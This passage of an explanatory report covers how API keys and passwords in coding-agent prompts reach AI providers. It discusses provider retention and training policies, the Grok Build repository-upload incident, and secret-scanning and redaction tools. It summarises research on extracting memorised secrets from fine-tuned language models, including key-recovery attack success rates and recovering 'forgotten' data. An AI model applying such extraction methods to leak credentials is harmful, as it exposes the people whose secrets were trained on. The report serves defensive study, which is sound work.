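Both designs keep employees away from the text, but the provider's software still reads it, whoever holds the encryption key. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that the company's software has to decrypt the data to scan it, wherever the data is stored.

OpenAI's general scheme for customer-held keys, which is older than PSP, illustrates why. OpenAI encrypts the text with a data key it generates, and the customer's master key then encrypts the data key. The master key never leaves the customer's cloud account, but the customer must permit OpenAI to encrypt and decrypt with it. The customer can withdraw that permission at any time, which makes the stored text unreadable. Anthropic has a similar scheme in which the customer's cloud provider logs every use of the key. The customer can see from the logs that the model provider's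 systems opened the data, but not what they did with it afterwards.

The customer must therefore trust that both the current monitoring software and its next version send out only the alert. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, proposes stronger technical guarantees, including remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify which software a server is running. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds such privacy infrastructure, and lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges. Updates are hard because each one replaces the software the customer has checked. A provider responding to an attack may also want to change its detection rules within hours, which leaves no time for an outside inspection. When the two plans became public, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its criteria for classing activity as unsafe.

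Customer-held storage also brings back a danger that ZDR had removed, because the company now owns an archive of everything its agents sent, including 37 copies of the `.env` file. If the cloud key in that file also opens the archive's storage, a thief who finds one copy of the key can collect all the other secrets in it. The company should put the archive in a separate cloud account that no developer's key can reach, and keep the decryption rights there too.

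### When employees and contractors may read prompts

Most API customers have neither EFS nor PSP, so the provider's staff can read their prompts in some circumstances, usually after an automatic flag. Most flags are probably wrong. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are real misuse. A classifier that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag about 109 sessions, and about 100 of those (92%) will belong to innocent customers. The main benefit of human review is that it can clear these customers, but the reviewer has to look at their files to do so.

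Limiting staff to flagged text still greatly reduces the number of secrets they can read. In the earlier example of a 30-day log, reviewers would see about 30 of the 30,000 requests that contain secrets, while an engineer with unrestricted access could read them all.

For Covered Models, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and only through a controlled path, for example after a flag. A tamper-proof log records each access, and reviewers cannot suppress entries. Eligible organisations can get audit logs of this access, so they do not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's account.

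Other providers set different limits on who may read prompts. In 2025, OpenAI's commitments to business customers allowed authorised employees to access API data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and allowed outside contractors bound by confidentiality to access it only to review for abuse. Microsoft required reviewers for its Azure models to be authorised employees, work from specially secured computers, and get a manager's approval for each period of access. Amazon described abuse detection on Bedrock as automated, with no human review. Some of these rules have already changed because of stronger models, so customers should check the current terms.

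An access log helps only if somebody compares it with the reasons for access. If the log shows 140 sessions opened in a month and the classifiers produced 130 flags, the other ten need an explanation, such as a support request from the customer. A provider can also reduce what each review reveals. Someone reviewing a port scan needs to know that the session contained a cloud key but almost never needs to see the key itself, so the review tool can mask it and require a second person's approval to show it. Review tools should also block copying and downloads, because a reviewer who pastes a transcript into a ticket creates a copy that the provider's deletion job will miss.

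Google's terms for unpaid use of the Gemini API let human reviewers read prompts even if no classifier has flagged them, so an ordinary debugging session can end up in front of a reviewer. Neither EFS nor PSP helps an individual here, because both are for business and API customers. A developer outside Europe who has tried a coding agent on the free quota in a folder with a real `.env` file should rotate the credentials in that file without waiting for news of a leak.

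## Keeping customers' secrets out of training data

Of all the ways a provider can use stored prompts, training its next model on them is the hardest to undo. If a log contains a database password, the provider can find that record and delete it. But each batch of training text slightly changes nearly all of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. This leaves no separate record of the password to delete, yet the model may still produce it when someone supplies the right text.

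A provider that discovers a customer's key in its training data can restore a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the key, then repeat the later training without the key. This removes the key's influence but can be very expensive. Unlearning, which is further training to suppress the key, is cheaper but less certain to work. An output filter can block the key in answers, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. None of these methods affects copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

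Rotation still protects the owner of a memorised credential, but only if the owner learns that the provider trained on it.

### Whether models give back the keys they saw

Researchers have extracted verbatim training text from language models since at least 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did it with OpenAI's GPT-2. Newer experiments use credentials or similar codes, and their results depend heavily on how the secret entered the training text.

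For *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, researchers took three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on code snippets containing 100 API keys from each of five services. When they gave each model slightly altered versions of the code, its most likely continuation contained the real key 28% to 44% of the time on average, depending on the model. A second attack, which trained another model on the first one's answers and sampled many candidate keys from it, raised this to between 35% and 49%. Most of the candidates were false, but a thief can test keys automatically.

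These models had little else to learn from their fine-tuning data, while a provider would mix a customer's key into far more text. The keys that deployed models reproduced had public copies, so this research gives no evidence that a commercial model has reproduced a key from a customer's prompt.

The provider's training method also matters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of an input and a response. For an input *x* and response tokens *y₁* to *y_T*, the loss is −Σ log p(*y_t* | *x*, *y₁* … *y_{t−1}*), so the model learns to predict the response from the input but is not trained to predict the input itself.

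At OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested what this means for secrets. They planted invented records in the training data, each with a random code in its response. In some runs the input also contained the code, and in others they had removed it from the input. Afterwards they hid the code and measured how highly the model ranked it among all the possibilities, using a score called exposure:

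exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code)

With 10,000 possible four-digit codes, the maximum score is about 13.3, for a code ranked first. A code ranked 5,000th, about what random guessing would give, scores 1.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to classify bank customers' questions, using training data in which a code appeared repeatedly. Median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the input lacked the code, but stayed below 1.2 even after 64 when the input included it. The second model had learned to copy the code from its input, and when the researchers put a different code there, it repeated the new one every time.

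In the `.env` example, the prompt contains the cloud key, and the model might repeat it in a command. Training only on the model's responses would then mostly teach the model to copy the key from the prompt. Two ordinary choices could remove this protection. If the provider trains on whole transcripts, the model has to predict the `.env` lines with nothing earlier to copy them from. If a filter removes the key from the prompt but misses it in the response, the result could be worse than no redaction, because it recreates the condition in which the code was easiest to recover.

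Training only on responses does not fully remove the risk. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German hospital records in which the names of patients and other people appeared only in the inputs. They then prompted the models with the text before each name and the name's first letter. A model with 1 billion parameters completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, though these included only 15 different names in both cases. For a model with 8 billion parameters, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. Because the models could guess some names before fine-tuning, this is weak evidence about long random keys. Salerno (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember*, also found that fine-tuning made smaller code models more vulnerable to extraction than larger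 ones.

A model that stops producing a secret may still retain it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned people's email addresses, then returned fewer of them after further training on unrelated text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own guesses, without supplying any real addresses. This raised the share of addresses recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. In one comparison the share rose from 42% to 63%, while a matched model that had never seen the addresses did not improve. The effect was much weaker after deliberate unlearning and for random strings, which is reassuring for API keys.

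### Who trains on what

Providers generally don't train on data from paying business customers, but often train on data from individuals. OpenAI excludes data from its API, ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out.

The largest change for programmers in 2026 came from GitHub, Microsoft's platform for hosting code. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 GitHub would train on Free, Pro and Pro+ users' interactions with its coding assistant Copilot unless they opted out. Users who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement stayed opted out. The data includes prompts, answers, code around the cursor, file names and the structure of the repository (a project's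 files and their history). GitHub may share it with Microsoft, but not with outside model providers.

GitHub does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code that Copilot is not currently processing. When a developer on a personal plan uses Copilot in a private repository, however, the code it handles can enter the training data. A developer editing a `.env` file could therefore contribute a password near the cursor. GitHub does exclude repositories owned by enterprises, which protects some companies whose contractors use personal plans.

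| Service | Does the provider train on prompts by default? | What changes this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | No | The organisation opts in, or a user sends feedback in some tools |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Yes | Opting out, or using Temporary Chat |
| Anthropic API | No | Express permission |
| Claude, consumer accounts, including coding sessions | If the model-improvement setting is on | Turning it off, or using incognito chats |
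| Gemini API, unpaid | Yes, outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Activating billing |
| Gemini API, paid | No | |
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, since April 24, 2026 | Opting out |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | |
| Grok, consumer accounts, in July 2026 | Yes | Opting out, for later data only |

An opt-in policy keeps secrets out of training by default. With opt-out, the user has to act, but may never have heard of the setting and may not own the secret. Under the Copilot terms, for example, a freelancer's choice determines whether a small client's database password can be used for training, unless the client's repository belongs to an enterprise.

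OpenAI has a separate control for training on "full environments" in Codex, its coding agent, and changing the ChatGPT training setting does not affect it. The term presumably covers the project folder the agent works in, including files the developer never mentioned. Anthropic excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, from its training data unless the user copies it into the conversation. That exclusion would probably not cover a `.env` file that a coding agent opened with its own file-reading tool, because the contents become part of the session.

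Feedback buttons can send more than a rating. When a Claude user presses thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation. OpenAI treats feedback in the Playground, its web page for trying out the API, as a way for API customers to opt in to sharing data for training. An engineer who pastes a failing prompt there and rates the answer can therefore share a secret that OpenAI would not have trained on by default.

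OpenAI also lets API customers choose to share evaluation data, fine-tuning data or ordinary inputs and outputs, for a single project or the whole organisation. A company that opts in should share data only from a project that no agent with access to real settings can use.

### The Grok Build uploads

A training setting does not necessarily control what the provider collects. The pseudonymous researcher cereblab showed this in July 2026 with version 0.2.93 of xAI's command-line coding agent (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*). The researcher ran the agent on test repositories containing fake secrets, and intercepted and decrypted its traffic.

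Grok Build sent data in two ways. Its requests to the model included the files the agent read, as with any cloud-based coding agent. One of these was a `.env` file with a fake API key and database password, which the agent sent unredacted. It also uploaded the same contents to storage in a session archive.

Separately, the tool uploaded the whole repository. cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" without reading any files, intercepted the upload, and reconstructed the project from it. The copy contained a marked file that the agent had never opened and the project's full history of changes. The test gave the same result on a second, unrelated repository.

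In the largest test, on a 12 GB repository of random files, the tool sent 5.10 GiB (about 5.5 GB) to storage before cereblab stopped the capture, while traffic to the model came to only about 192 KB. The resulting ratio of roughly 27,800 to 1, which drew much of the attention, mainly reflects the size of the test repository. The reconstructed project is better evidence because it shows exactly what left the machine.

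Turning off "Improve the model" did not stop the tool from uploading the entire repository, because that setting controlled only training. A separate setting on xAI's server controlled collection, and the server still instructed the tool to upload.

The capture showed that the tool sent the data and that xAI's servers accepted it for storage in a Google Cloud storage bucket named in the program. It did not show that xAI trained on the data or that employees read it, and cereblab claimed neither. The fake secrets did not look like real keys, so the tests would not have detected a filter that recognised real key formats. The `.env` file had been committed to the repository, so the tests did not show what would happen to a file that git was set to ignore.

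According to TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*, xAI had advertised that nothing from the codebase reached its servers during a session. The FTC can treat that sort of promise as deceptive if it is false. On July 13, the same version of the tool stopped uploading because xAI had changed the setting on its server. The Hacker News reported that xAI responded on X, without a security advisory. The company said that it never stored code from enterprise teams with zero data retention, and that other users could run `/privacy` to disable retention and delete data already uploaded. cereblab tested the command and found that it changed what xAI kept but not what the tool sent.

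Elon Musk promised that xAI would delete all previously uploaded user data. On July 15, xAI published the tool's source code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found that the function for uploading session data now only returned an error. He also quoted a company statement that xAI had respected users' choice to disable data upload. That statement is hard to reconcile with the capture, unless xAI meant a different setting from "Improve the model".

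Musk also defended keeping some data, saying it helped with debugging. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, the newsletter writer Gergely objected that a repository's history does not help with debugging but could be useful for training. That suspicion is reasonable, but it does not establish what xAI did with the data.

Customers still needed to rotate their exposed keys after SpaceXAI deleted their data. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* listed what remained unknown, including how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had accessed it, and how customers could verify the deletion. Even complete deletion does not remove a key from copies made earlier or from a model already trained on it.

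Users therefore needed to replace every credential in files the agent had read, files the repository tracked, and the repository's history. The history is easy to overlook. If a developer committed a cloud key in 2023 and removed it the next day, the key is no longer in the current files but remains in the uploaded history, and GitGuardian's figures suggest it may well still work.

### Safeguards before a prompt enters a training set

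The most reliable safeguard is never to collect the prompt for training. A provider should label each request with the account type and the user's training choice when it arrives, and copy the request into the training collection only if both allow it. If either label is missing, for example because the request came through a router, the provider should leave the request out. It should check the user's choice again just before building a dataset, since the user may have since opted out.

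The remaining data needs secret scanning, which "Finding credentials in prompts" explains. The scan has to cover the model's responses as well as the prompts and tool results, since a credential left only in the response could be easier to extract. If the scanner finds a working credential, dropping the whole session is safer than removing only that string, because the same key may appear elsewhere in a form the scanner missed.

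The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators examined how OpenAI prepared ChatGPT conversations for training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had separated the conversations from accounts, used only a small share of them, and run them through another company's filter. The filter caught only part of what the law counts as personal information, but the regulators accepted that the measures together greatly reduced the risk from training on conversations.

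OpenAI told the regulators that it had since built its own masking tool, which found 98–99% of the personal information in a public benchmark after training on a small part of that benchmark. The tool wrongly flagged 3–6% of other text. The regulators relied on OpenAI's account because the company had refused them access to its systems.

Those figures are for personal information, and API keys may be easier or harder to detect. By the rough rates in "How a secret reaches a model provider and where copies remain", 1,000 to 4,600 of every million sessions would include a credential. If a scanner detected credentials equally well, at 98–99%, it would miss between 10 and 92 of those sessions.

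To deal with secrets it fails to keep out of training data, the provider should record which request each training example came from, what the user had agreed to, and which datasets and models used the example. If a customer later reports that its `.env` file went to the provider, staff can find out whether any model was trained on it. Keeping these records conflicts with separating conversations from accounts, which protects users if someone steals the training set. A provider can reconcile the two by giving each example a random identifier and keeping the list that connects identifiers to accounts in a separate system that only a few people can access.

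The last safeguard is to test the trained model before release. The provider can plant fake keys in the training data and then try to extract them, along with fake keys it never planted, to see how well guessing alone would do. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden, and replaced by another one. If the model repeats a key that the tester supplied in the prompt, that doesn't show that it memorized the key in training.

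The design of the test can change measured exposure considerably. When each code appeared eight times in the training of a small model, moving the appearances from the start to the end raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. In another model, whose learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) shrank during training, the same move lowered it from 8.76 to 1.32. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every planted code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the researchers mixed in codes that appeared more or less often.

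A provider should therefore plant fake keys throughout training, repeating some as often as an agent resends its history (37 times in the `.env` example), and then try to extract them. Because of the results in *Sleeping Secrets*, it should try again after fine-tuning the model, especially if customers will be able to fine-tune it themselves. A failed extraction does not prove that a better attack would fail. If a planted key comes out, the provider should assume that real ones can too. It should then return to a version of the model saved before that data went in, and use its records of where the data came from to tell the affected customers which credentials to rotate.

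## Finding credentials in prompts

Before a provider can keep credentials out of training data or mask them in a review tool, it has to find them. Scanners combine four methods. They search for known formats, measure how random a string looks, have a language model label the text, or ask the issuer of a key whether it still works. The `.env` file from the earlier example shows how the methods differ. With the sample keys that Amazon prints in its documentation, it might read:

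```
AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE
AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY
DB_PASSWORD=sunflower
```

A thief needs both Amazon values to use the cloud account. The last line is the password of the `app` database account.

### Fixed formats and checksums

Many issuers start their keys with a fixed prefix. Amazon's long-lived key IDs consist of `AKIA` and 16 capital letters or digits, so a scanner can find them with a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. `AKIA[A-Z0-9]{16}` matches the first line of the file. The value on the second line has no such prefix, so a rule has to look for a neighbouring name such as `aws_secret`, and it fails if an error message prints the value alone.

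A checksum makes it nearly certain that a matching string is a token. In 2021, GitHub replaced its tokens of 40 hexadecimal digits, which looked exactly like the hashes that identify code changes, with tokens that start with prefixes such as `ghp_`. GitHub expected the prefix alone to cut false alarms to 0.5%. The last six characters of the new tokens are a checksum, which a scanner can check against the rest of the token without contacting GitHub. Six random letters and digits would match about once in 57 billion tries, and a placeholder such as `ghp_` followed by 36 x's fails the test.

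Formats change, however. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that tokens starting with `ghs_` would grow from 40 characters to about 520. The rule `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` requires 36 letters or digits after the prefix, but the new tokens have an app number and then an underscore there, so the rule can miss them. The pattern GitHub now recommends also accepts dots, hyphens and underscores, and any length of 36 characters or more.

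A rule can also fail because of the characters next to a key. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from 24 rules in Mishra's own scanner and placed them in different kinds of text, such as settings files and web addresses. In ten of these kinds of text, the right rule found at least 99.76% of the keys. When a key ended in a hyphen, the rate fell to 52%. The affected rules required a word boundary at the end, and a hyphen followed by a quotation mark does not count as one. One in 64 keys for the email service SendGrid ends in a hyphen, and the scanner missed all of these without warning.

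Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, had a different fault. It accepts only certain characters after a key, so it missed every key in some contexts for six of the nine key types it detects. TruffleHog, a third scanner, had no such weakness but covered the fewest types. Mishra's first attempted repair broke two rules in a case they had handled correctly, so a provider should rerun all its tests after changing a rule. Because the test keys came from the rules themselves, these results measure the rules' consistency and are only weak evidence of how many real secrets they would find.

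A scanner has to decode an API request before searching the prompt for keys. Requests usually travel as JSON, a text format that writes a line break as `\n`. If a key starting with `AKIA` begins a new line, the raw request has the letter n directly before it, and a rule that requires a word boundary there misses the key. The scanner may also need to decode values inside the request. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers, stores secrets in Base64, an encoding that turns `sunflower` into `c3VuZmxvd2Vy`. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more* (2025), its scanner finds Base64 versions of keys from outside cloud companies.

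### Randomness tests

Machines choose keys at random, and people mostly write words. An entropy test uses this difference. For each character in a string, the scanner computes the share *p* of positions that the character fills, and then calculates

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

in bits per character. Amazon's sample secret key scores 4.66. The password `sunflower` scores 3.17. If the scanner flags everything above 4.5, it finds the key without knowing anything about Amazon's formats and misses the password.

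A scanner that flags only strings with more than 4.5 bits of entropy per character would miss most passwords, including strong ones. A string of *n* characters can score at most log₂ *n*, so it needs at least 23 different characters to exceed 4.5. A random 16-character password cannot score more than 4, although nobody could guess it. With a lower threshold, the scanner flags ordinary identifiers. Hexadecimal strings also cannot score more than 4, because they use only 16 digits. A scanner therefore needs a lower threshold to find hexadecimal keys, but it then also flags the commit hashes that are common in coding sessions. A sample key would be a false alarm too, since it doesn't give access to anything.

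Scanners therefore often use entropy as a fallback for strings that no named rule has matched. The fallback in Mishra's scanner considers only quoted strings of 20 or more characters, but values in `.env` files often have no quotation marks. It also excludes strings with dots, so it skips SendGrid keys. It caught the Google Cloud keys that their own rule had missed, because they have no dots, but reported them at medium instead of high severity.

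### Language models that label text

Language models, like people, can recognise `sunflower` as a password from the name in front of it. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal data and secrets. Anyone can download it, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses 50 million for each token, because it sends each token through 4 of 128 alternative blocks in every layer.

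The model reads up to 128,000 tokens at once and gives each one a label. There are eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and API keys. Each category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of an item and for an item of a single token, and one more label for ordinary text makes 33. If the model splits the password `sunflower` into `sun` and `flower`, it should label them as the beginning and end of a secret. A decoding step then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text and rules out impossible ones, such as an end without a beginning. Users can adjust this step to flag more or less text.

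Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of real items that the detector finds. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has an F1 of 97.43% on a public benchmark of personal data, with 96.79% precision and 98.08% recall. OpenAI calculated these figures after correcting some of the benchmark's labels. According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), another model reviewed items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled, and OpenAI stopped counting about 10,000 of them as errors. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. OpenAI did not correct labelled items that Privacy Filter had missed, because the reviewing model agreed with people on those items only 85% of the time.

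That benchmark says little about API keys, since the only secrets in it are passwords, PINs and one-time codes. The card reports separate results for secrets in code:

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, original labels | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Personal data, corrected labels | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Secrets in code, by token, corrected labels | 75.0% | 96.5% | 84.4% |
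| Secrets in code, by exact match, corrected labels | Not reported | Not reported | 62.4% |
| Invented secrets, with a clue before the value | 98.7% | 70.8% | Not reported |
| Invented secrets, with a clue after the value | 100% | 41.6% | Not reported |
| Invented secrets, with no clue | 100% | 36.1% | Not reported |

In code, a quarter of the tokens that the model flagged as secret were not secret. The lower score for exact matches means it often marked too much or too little of a secret. How much this matters depends on the secret. Half of a 40-character key is useless to a thief, but `flower` reveals most of the password `sunflower`.

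The code came from CredData, which *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) called the only public benchmark for credentials written into code. CredData does not contain agent transcripts, which include error messages and process listings. The invented examples suggest that Privacy Filter may miss secrets there, since it missed nearly two-thirds of those that came without a clue. A format rule would find `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` without any surrounding text. A clue also weakens with distance and has practically no effect beyond about 1,000 tokens, because each of the model's eight layers covers only 128 tokens in either direction.

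OpenAI uses a further-trained version of Privacy Filter for its own privacy work. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, August edition) describes the model as one layer of protection, not a guarantee of anonymity. In a test on legal and medical texts, further training on a tenth of the available examples raised F1 from 54% to 96%. A provider that wanted the same gain on prompts would need labelled examples. Labelling real prompts means having people read customers' secrets, so invented examples are safer.

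Tests on invented examples can understate how often a classifier mistakes harmless text for a secret. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested their classifier for ChatGPT conversations on artificial strings, and it mistook 0.24% of the placeholders for real keys. On real conversations that a pattern search had picked out, it wrongly flagged at least 7.7% of those that contained no real secret, a rate about 30 times as high.

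Language models can also check the alerts of other scanners. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a model that examines how a program uses a value, such as whether it passes the value to a database. The model removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers confirmed as false. GitHub reports that detection remained strong but doesn't give a figure for real secrets the model discarded.

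### Asking the issuer

The most direct way to check whether a key works is to try it. For the `.env` file, a scanner would send both Amazon values to Amazon's function for looking up a key's owner. A reply with an account number means the key works, and a refusal means it was revoked or never existed. GitHub's scanner runs this check for a growing list of issuers, and for some keys it also retrieves the owner and creation date. *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March*, an article on DevOps.com, reports that GitHub added such checks for AI services and developer tools in 2026.

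A scanner probably cannot test a database password such as `sunflower`, because no issuer can confirm it and the database is likely to be on a private network. A failed check therefore does not prove that a string is harmless. A model provider would probably need the customer's permission to try a key, though the customer could run the check instead. Trying a key can also trigger the customer's security alerts, because the customer may treat any use from an unknown address as theft.

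A model provider can check keys for its own service without another company's permission. If a prompt contains an OpenAI project key, for example, OpenAI can compare it with its records. A provider's own keys are the easiest credentials for it to identify with certainty, so it has little excuse for missing them.

### Why half the alerts can be wrong

As with flags for misuse, false alarms can outnumber real finds because credentials are rare in prompts. Suppose a provider scans 10 million requests, 1% of which contain a credential, with a scanner that catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 98,000 requests and wrongly flag 99,000.

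| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a credential | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| Without a credential | 9,900,000 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 197,000 |

Only 49.7% of the alerts are right. In general, if *p* is the share of requests with a credential, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 0.1% of prompts contain credentials, which is closer to the rates measured per session, precision drops to about 9%. The provider would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% to raise it to about 91%. Improving recall hardly helps, because catching every credential would add only 2,000 correct alerts to the 98,000 in the table and leave precision at about 50%.

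A second check helps much more. If a model like GitHub's removed 75.76% of the 99,000 false alarms and kept every real credential, about 24,000 false alarms would remain and precision would rise to 80%. This estimate is optimistic because GitHub measured its model on code and on its own alerts.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per request is also harder to reach than it sounds, because an agent's request can contain thousands of lines. Mishra's scanner raised ten alerts, all false, on 292,527 lines of real code. At that rate, about one in ten requests with 3,000 lines of code would trigger a false alarm. Some scanners do far worse. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on web applications. The best reached 86.3% precision and 77.8% recall, while another raised 1,402 false alarms, mainly because compressed JavaScript contains many strings that resemble keys.

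If an agent sends the same file 37 times, the scanner raises 37 alerts for one key, or for one harmless hash that it mistakes for a key. Grouping alerts by a keyed hash of the matched string reduces them to one. Resending the file does not help a format rule find a key it missed, because the rule gives the same result on the same text every time.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the provider does after a match, which the section "Choosing whether to refuse, redact, warn or do nothing" covers.

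### Removing secrets before they leave

A customer can also remove secrets from a prompt before sending it. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, compared eight ways of protecting prompts. Four of them work today:

- answering simple requests with a small model on the customer's machine
- replacing sensitive text with placeholders, and putting the originals back in the answer
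- having a local model rephrase the prompt
- swapping some words at random for similar ones

The other four were running the model in isolated hardware, splitting it between customer and provider, computing on encrypted data, and dividing the data among several servers. Most of these were only simulated, so the results are little evidence of how they would work in actual use.

The test set had 1,300 invented prompts with 4,014 marked items. In 300 prompts made of settings files and similar text, redaction let 16.2% of the marked items through word for word. The paper's recommendations give 24.4% for redaction alone, so the 16.2% figure is approximate. Adding rephrasing (21.4%) or random word swaps (24.4%) did not help. Using the local model for simple requests and leaving the others unprotected let 24.2% through. Combining the local model with redaction reduced this to 4.2%, and adding rephrasing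 reduced it to 3.6%.

The local model accounted for most of the difference because it handled 75% of these prompts without sending them out, so they could not leak. It handled 38% of prompts with proprietary code. The prompts were generated from 14 templates, so real work may be harder to keep local.

Pattern matching alone caught every Amazon key ID in these tests but missed all the passwords. Redaction added about 19 milliseconds per prompt, and rephrasing added about two and a half seconds. Redaction also made answers worse. In 50 comparisons on the settings files, a small model judged the answer to the original prompt better 80% of the time.

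If an agent sees `API_KEY` where a key should be, it may conclude that the key is missing or write a command that does not run. SlotGuard, a system by Xia and Park, tries to avoid this by replacing each secret with a random value of the same format, so a key that starts with `AKIA` becomes another string that starts with `AKIA`. A table on the customer's machine links each false value to the real one. When the model asks to run a command with the false key, SlotGuard inserts the real key just before the command runs.

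On 200 test tasks with four models, the success rate was 93.5–100% for unprotected prompts. It fell to 2.5% with generic redaction and 20.5–38.5% with placeholders that named the type of data. With SlotGuard, it was 89.5–100%.

The stand-ins preserve the agent's performance but do not improve detection. In 200 sessions with 852 planted credentials, 23.5% of the credentials leaked with typed placeholders, and the same share leaked with stand-ins alone. That share corresponds to the 200 credentials that had been split into pieces, which no single match could catch. When SlotGuard also kept a record of related strings during a session, no credentials leaked. Because the credentials were planted, the result does not show how many natural ones SlotGuard would miss. SlotGuard's rules take about 14 microseconds per turn, while its optional language model for sensitive names takes about 0.7 seconds.

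Stand-ins can also create work for the provider, whose scanner will probably flag the false `AKIA` string because SlotGuard designed it to look like a real key. The provider can confirm that the string grants no access only by checking the customer's table or asking the issuer.

### Where to run the scan

A scanner on the customer's machine can stop a secret before any other company receives it. Unlike scanners elsewhere, it can also read the `.env` file and search every outgoing prompt for the exact values. This finds a password like `sunflower` without guessing, but it also masks the word in a gardening article. Every developer needs to have the scanner installed, and it has to cover tool results as well as typed text.

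A gateway, a server through which a company sends all its AI traffic, applies one set of rules to every developer who uses it. It receives whole requests but no information about how the agent will use a value, so it cannot easily put real secrets back into local commands. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a gateway add-on that checks only the last user message by default. With that setting, a `.env` file in a tool result or an earlier turn could pass through unexamined.

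A single scanner run by the provider covers all customers, including those who have never thought about the problem. The secret has already left the customer by then, so the provider can only keep it from spreading. The scan has to run before the request reaches the log, or the log will hold the secret as text until something removes it. Scanning in memory is compatible with zero data retention, as long as the alert does not quote the secret.

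Two large cloud companies sell such scanning as an option that customers must configure. Amazon's is part of Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes it as a context-dependent machine-learning filter to which customers can add their own patterns, and AWS's *GuardrailPiiEntityFilter* lists the built-in types. Google's is Model Armor. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends the advanced version because the basic one covers few types, mostly American. Gateways can build on these services. Bifrost, for example, sends text to Model Armor and then either blocks the request or passes on the redacted version.

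| Service | Credentials it recognises without custom patterns | What it can do with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon key IDs and secret keys, passwords | Block the request or mask the value |
| Google Model Armor, basic | Google Cloud credentials and API keys | Inspect only |
| Google Model Armor, advanced | The types the customer selects | Inspect, or redact with a template |
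| Privacy Filter, which customers run themselves | Passwords, API keys and other credentials | Mark or mask the value |

The ready-made lists cover each company's own keys better than other companies' keys. A customer that sends Amazon keys to a Gemini model under the basic version of Model Armor gets no alert. Amazon's list has no entry for GitHub tokens, so Amazon's customers have to add a pattern for them. GitHub's scanner now also works inside coding agents, through a connection that lets them call outside tools. Developers can use it to check code before they publish it, but by then the agent may already have sent the model provider any file it has read.

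## Choosing whether to refuse, redact, warn or do nothing

When a provider's scanner flags the `.env` file in request 4, the provider has to decide what to do while the developer's agent waits. It can refuse the request, hide the credentials from the model, hide them only in its logs, warn the customer, report the key to the company that issued it, or do nothing. Refusing the request or hiding the credentials reduces the number of copies, but only a warning or a report can get the key replaced, so a provider will usually need more than one response.

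### Doing nothing

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published no general rule for credentials in API prompts. OpenAI's API data rules cover automated checks for misuse and a scan of images and files for child sexual abuse material, but not passwords or keys. OpenAI announced that it used a version of Privacy Filter in its own work but did not specify whether that included API prompts.

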